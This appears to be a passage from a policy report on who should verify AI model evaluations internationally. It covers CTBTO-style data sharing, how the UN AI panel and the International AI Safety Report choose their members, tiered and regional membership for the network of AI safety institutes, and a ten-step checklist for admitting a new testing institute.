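A state can also question a finding without running its own tests, if it has the evidence. For example, more than 300 stations around the world record ground vibrations, sounds and radioactive particles, and send the data to the CTBTO in Vienna, the organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. All 187 states that have signed the treaty are entitled to the raw data and the CTBTO's analysis. When North Korea carried out its largest nuclear test in September 2017, Kenya had a right to the same recordings as the United States. The CTBTO leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

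Few designs give states more equal access to evidence than the CTBTO's, but states' ability to use that evidence is much less equal. Well over 100 states have set up national data centres. Some employ specialists who process the raw signals, while staff at others mainly read the CTBTO's bulletins. It is unclear how many states could catch a mistake in the CTBTO's analysis, but surely far fewer than the 187 that have signed the treaty. The CTBTO offers poorer states free software, computers and training, which probably help them more than additional data would.

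The system also depends on the countries that host the stations. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles temporarily stopped sending data. Russia said that sending this data was voluntary. All signatories lost the same data and could see that it was missing, whereas B would not know if A's institute quietly left a test out of its report.

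AI institutes could share the full logs of their tests on open models with every government, including those outside the Network. A hacking test with 400 tasks and five runs of each produces 2,000 transcripts. Without paying for any of the runs, a Kenyan tester could read 100 transcripts in about two working days, at ten minutes each, and might notice that a grader had misread Kiswahili. Institutes couldn't share transcripts that contain working instructions for a pathogen. For those tests, they could publish the settings and scores and let a few cleared readers from outside the Network examine the full logs.

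### Who sits on the scientific panels

Deciding which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept takes more than laboratory skill. Two international panels give scientists from many countries a say on the evidence behind these decisions, and the panels choose their members differently.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, considering expertise and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may have the same nationality, so the United States and China can each hold at most 5% of the seats. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

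In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. Of the 193 member states, 72 didn't vote.

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, has a panel nominated mostly by governments. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each named a representative for the first full report, published in January 2025. The countries were largely those Britain had invited to its 2023 AI summit. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). The United States and China both took part. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers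 decide what the report says.

The UN's method gives people a more equal chance to take part. A scientist from Bolivia could apply to the UN panel, but she could join the Safety Report's panel only if the organisers invited Bolivia and its government then chose her. The Safety Report's method was initially better at getting the main AI powers to work on the same document, but that advantage may not last, since the United States reportedly declined to back the second report in February 2026.

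Requiring regional balance may make the panel's conclusions more acceptable to the 117 states that approved it, but the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, voted against the panel, and the panel has no power to examine those developers' models. Neither panel tests models itself, so both are better suited to advising on which dangers matter and what a pass mark should mean than to confirming that a particular model has passed.

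### Tiers, rotating seats and regional institutes

The Network could give more states a role without giving them all the same role. Just before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested three tiers in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

| Tier | Who belongs | Vote | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Yes | All |
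| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is only beginning | No | Some |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | No | Some, mostly within particular projects |

The proposal would help small states, which could join a working group before they had built an institute. Adan and colleagues also suggest joint funding for members that can't afford to take part, and short projects in which new participants could prove themselves. If a project went badly, the problems would not extend beyond it.

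But the proposal contains no procedure for moving up. If the Network had applied the core criterion strictly in November 2024, South Korea, France, Australia and Kenya would all have started as associates. All but Kenya would have moved up within about a year by opening or announcing an institute, without having to test a model correctly. If states can move up by paying for an institute, rich states can do so easily, while Kenya may remain an associate however good its testers become.

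The associate tier also mixes two kinds of state. It would hold beginners, but Adan and colleagues also propose it for countries such as China, which does serious work on AI safety but which the United States regards as a rival. B couldn't tell from the label whether an associate lacked skill or political acceptance. Practice can help a beginner, but China could pass every test and remain an associate. Recording skill and political access separately would be more honest, so that China might have a full entry for hacking tests and no right to see confidential models.

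States in a lower tier can move up if members publish the requirements, decide on applications by a deadline, and let someone other than the existing core members hear appeals. States should also sometimes move down. The Common Criteria's two tiers partly meet these conditions, since Poland moved into the upper tier and Britain left it.

Adan and colleagues propose a similar division for the Network's secretariat. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent seats, and one to three other core members would take turns. If all eight other members of the Network were core members and served yearly terms, each would serve one year in eight with one rotating seat, or three years in eight with three. The proposal allows for more rotation as other institutes develop.

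*Safer together* compares other arrangements for the secretariat. Rotating the whole secretariat shares out influence but loses experience at each change. A permanent home in one country is more stable but can look biased. Placing it in the UN or the OECD offers legitimacy but slows decisions. The Network has made Britain its coordinator, which brings it closest to a permanent home in one country.

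The Network could allocate seats by both skill and region, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does on its governing board. Some of the board's 35 seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's statute reserves others for the most advanced country in each region not represented in that group. The rest are elected. Under the same rule, the best AI institute in Africa would have a seat even if ten others in the world were better. Politics would still matter, as it did in 1977, when the board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

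Regional institutes are another way to reduce the cost of entry. Both *Safer together* and Adan and colleagues suggest them, and the EU already holds one seat in the Network on behalf of all its members. If each of the African Union's 55 members paid $200,000 a year, a joint institute would have $11 million, slightly more than Congress allowed the American institute for 2024. The WHO also accepts regional systems under its rules, which is a precedent for judging a regional institute as a whole.

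The saving would leave each state with less influence. One African seat would give 55 states between them the same vote as Singapore, and the country that hosted the institute would probably provide many of its staff. The institute could reduce these problems by publishing dissents from its national experts and by letting a member state that later built a good institute of its own qualify separately, as France has done alongside the EU.

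### Would a wider group be less safe and less skilled?

There are two good arguments for keeping the Network small. First, each additional institute with access to a secret model is another place it could be stolen from. If each member had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, ten members would have about a 10% chance of at least one, and 40 members about a 33% chance. Second, new members may know less, and a group that decides by consensus may settle for methods that its weakest member can follow. Adan and colleagues raise both concerns and advise against sharing unreleased models across the Network even at its present size.

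The security argument is a reason to limit which members hold secret models, but it doesn't justify limiting membership itself. Members without access to secret models can still vote on test methods, take part in exercises on open models and read redacted results. If only five of forty members hold secret models, the leak risk is the same as for a group of five, or about 5% a year on the same assumption.

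Admitting more states doesn't have to lower technical skill. The OPCW has a wide membership, but it sends samples only to laboratories that pass its proficiency test. A wide membership can still slow the writing of methods, which is a problem when AI tests go out of date within months. Small groups of qualified institutes should therefore probably draft new methods, with the whole membership deciding only what counts as a pass.

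Supporters of a wider group reply that outsiders will reject whatever a small club of allies finds. This is plausible, but wide membership doesn't guarantee acceptance. The OPCW has 193 members, and Russia still rejected its findings that Syria had used chemical weapons. Even so, in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. Alliances explain some of those votes, so the result is weak evidence that open membership made the findings persuasive. But other states could have ignored a report by the United States and its closest allies more easily, and OPCW membership gave Syria the chance to nominate a laboratory.

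Wider membership therefore seems worthwhile when the group wants to persuade states outside it, as long as it restricts secret models to the institutes that need them. Wider membership is much less useful if B only wants a second opinion for its own hospitals, because one competent institute with the right access is enough for that.

### A checklist for admitting a verifier

B, or a group such as the Network, could admit a new institute by taking the following steps in order. The early steps cost little, and they set the requirements before anyone knows who will apply.

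1. **Name the task.** Decide which claim the institute will check, such as whether a model can carry out a given set of hacking tasks. Don't ask it to be good at AI safety in general.
2. **Publish the pass rule.** State the highest acceptable false-pass rate and false-fail rate, the number of test items and the number of rounds. Set the false-pass rate by what a wrong pass would cost the people who rely on it.
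3. **Let anyone apply.** Accept regional institutes and those of rivals, and give a reason in writing for every refusal. If the reason is political, say so and don't call it a lack of skill.
4. **Pay for entry where necessary.** Cover computing, translation, accreditation and at least one unscored trial round. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that the accreditation bodies behind the main international standard for managing AI are almost all in the global North, so a requirement that looks neutral can be much harder to meet in Nairobi than in London.
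5. **Check independence with one form for everyone.** Ask who appoints the head, who can block a report and who pays. Existing members should fill in the same form and publish their answers.
6. **Test under code numbers.** Give every institute the same models, access and time, and include planted abilities and harmless models. Markers shouldn't know whose work they are reading. Keep failed rounds on the record, but pay for a second attempt.
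7. **Watch one real evaluation.** Send observers from at least two states that are not close allies of each other. They should look for things that a prepared test can miss, such as pressure from a minister or a developer that withholds access.
8. **Admit it for the task it passed.** List the models, methods and languages that the entry covers. From that day, accept the institute's results on the same terms as those of any other institute with the same entry.
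9. **Give it real work.** Choose by lot among the qualified institutes whose clearance and access suit the case. If that always excludes the same institutes, ask the developer or government concerned to justify it. Publish how much work goes to each region.
10. **Retest everyone, founders included.** Repeat the test at least once a year and after any major change in staff, funding or political control. Suspend only the entries that fail, tell everyone who relied on them, and set a date for the next attempt.
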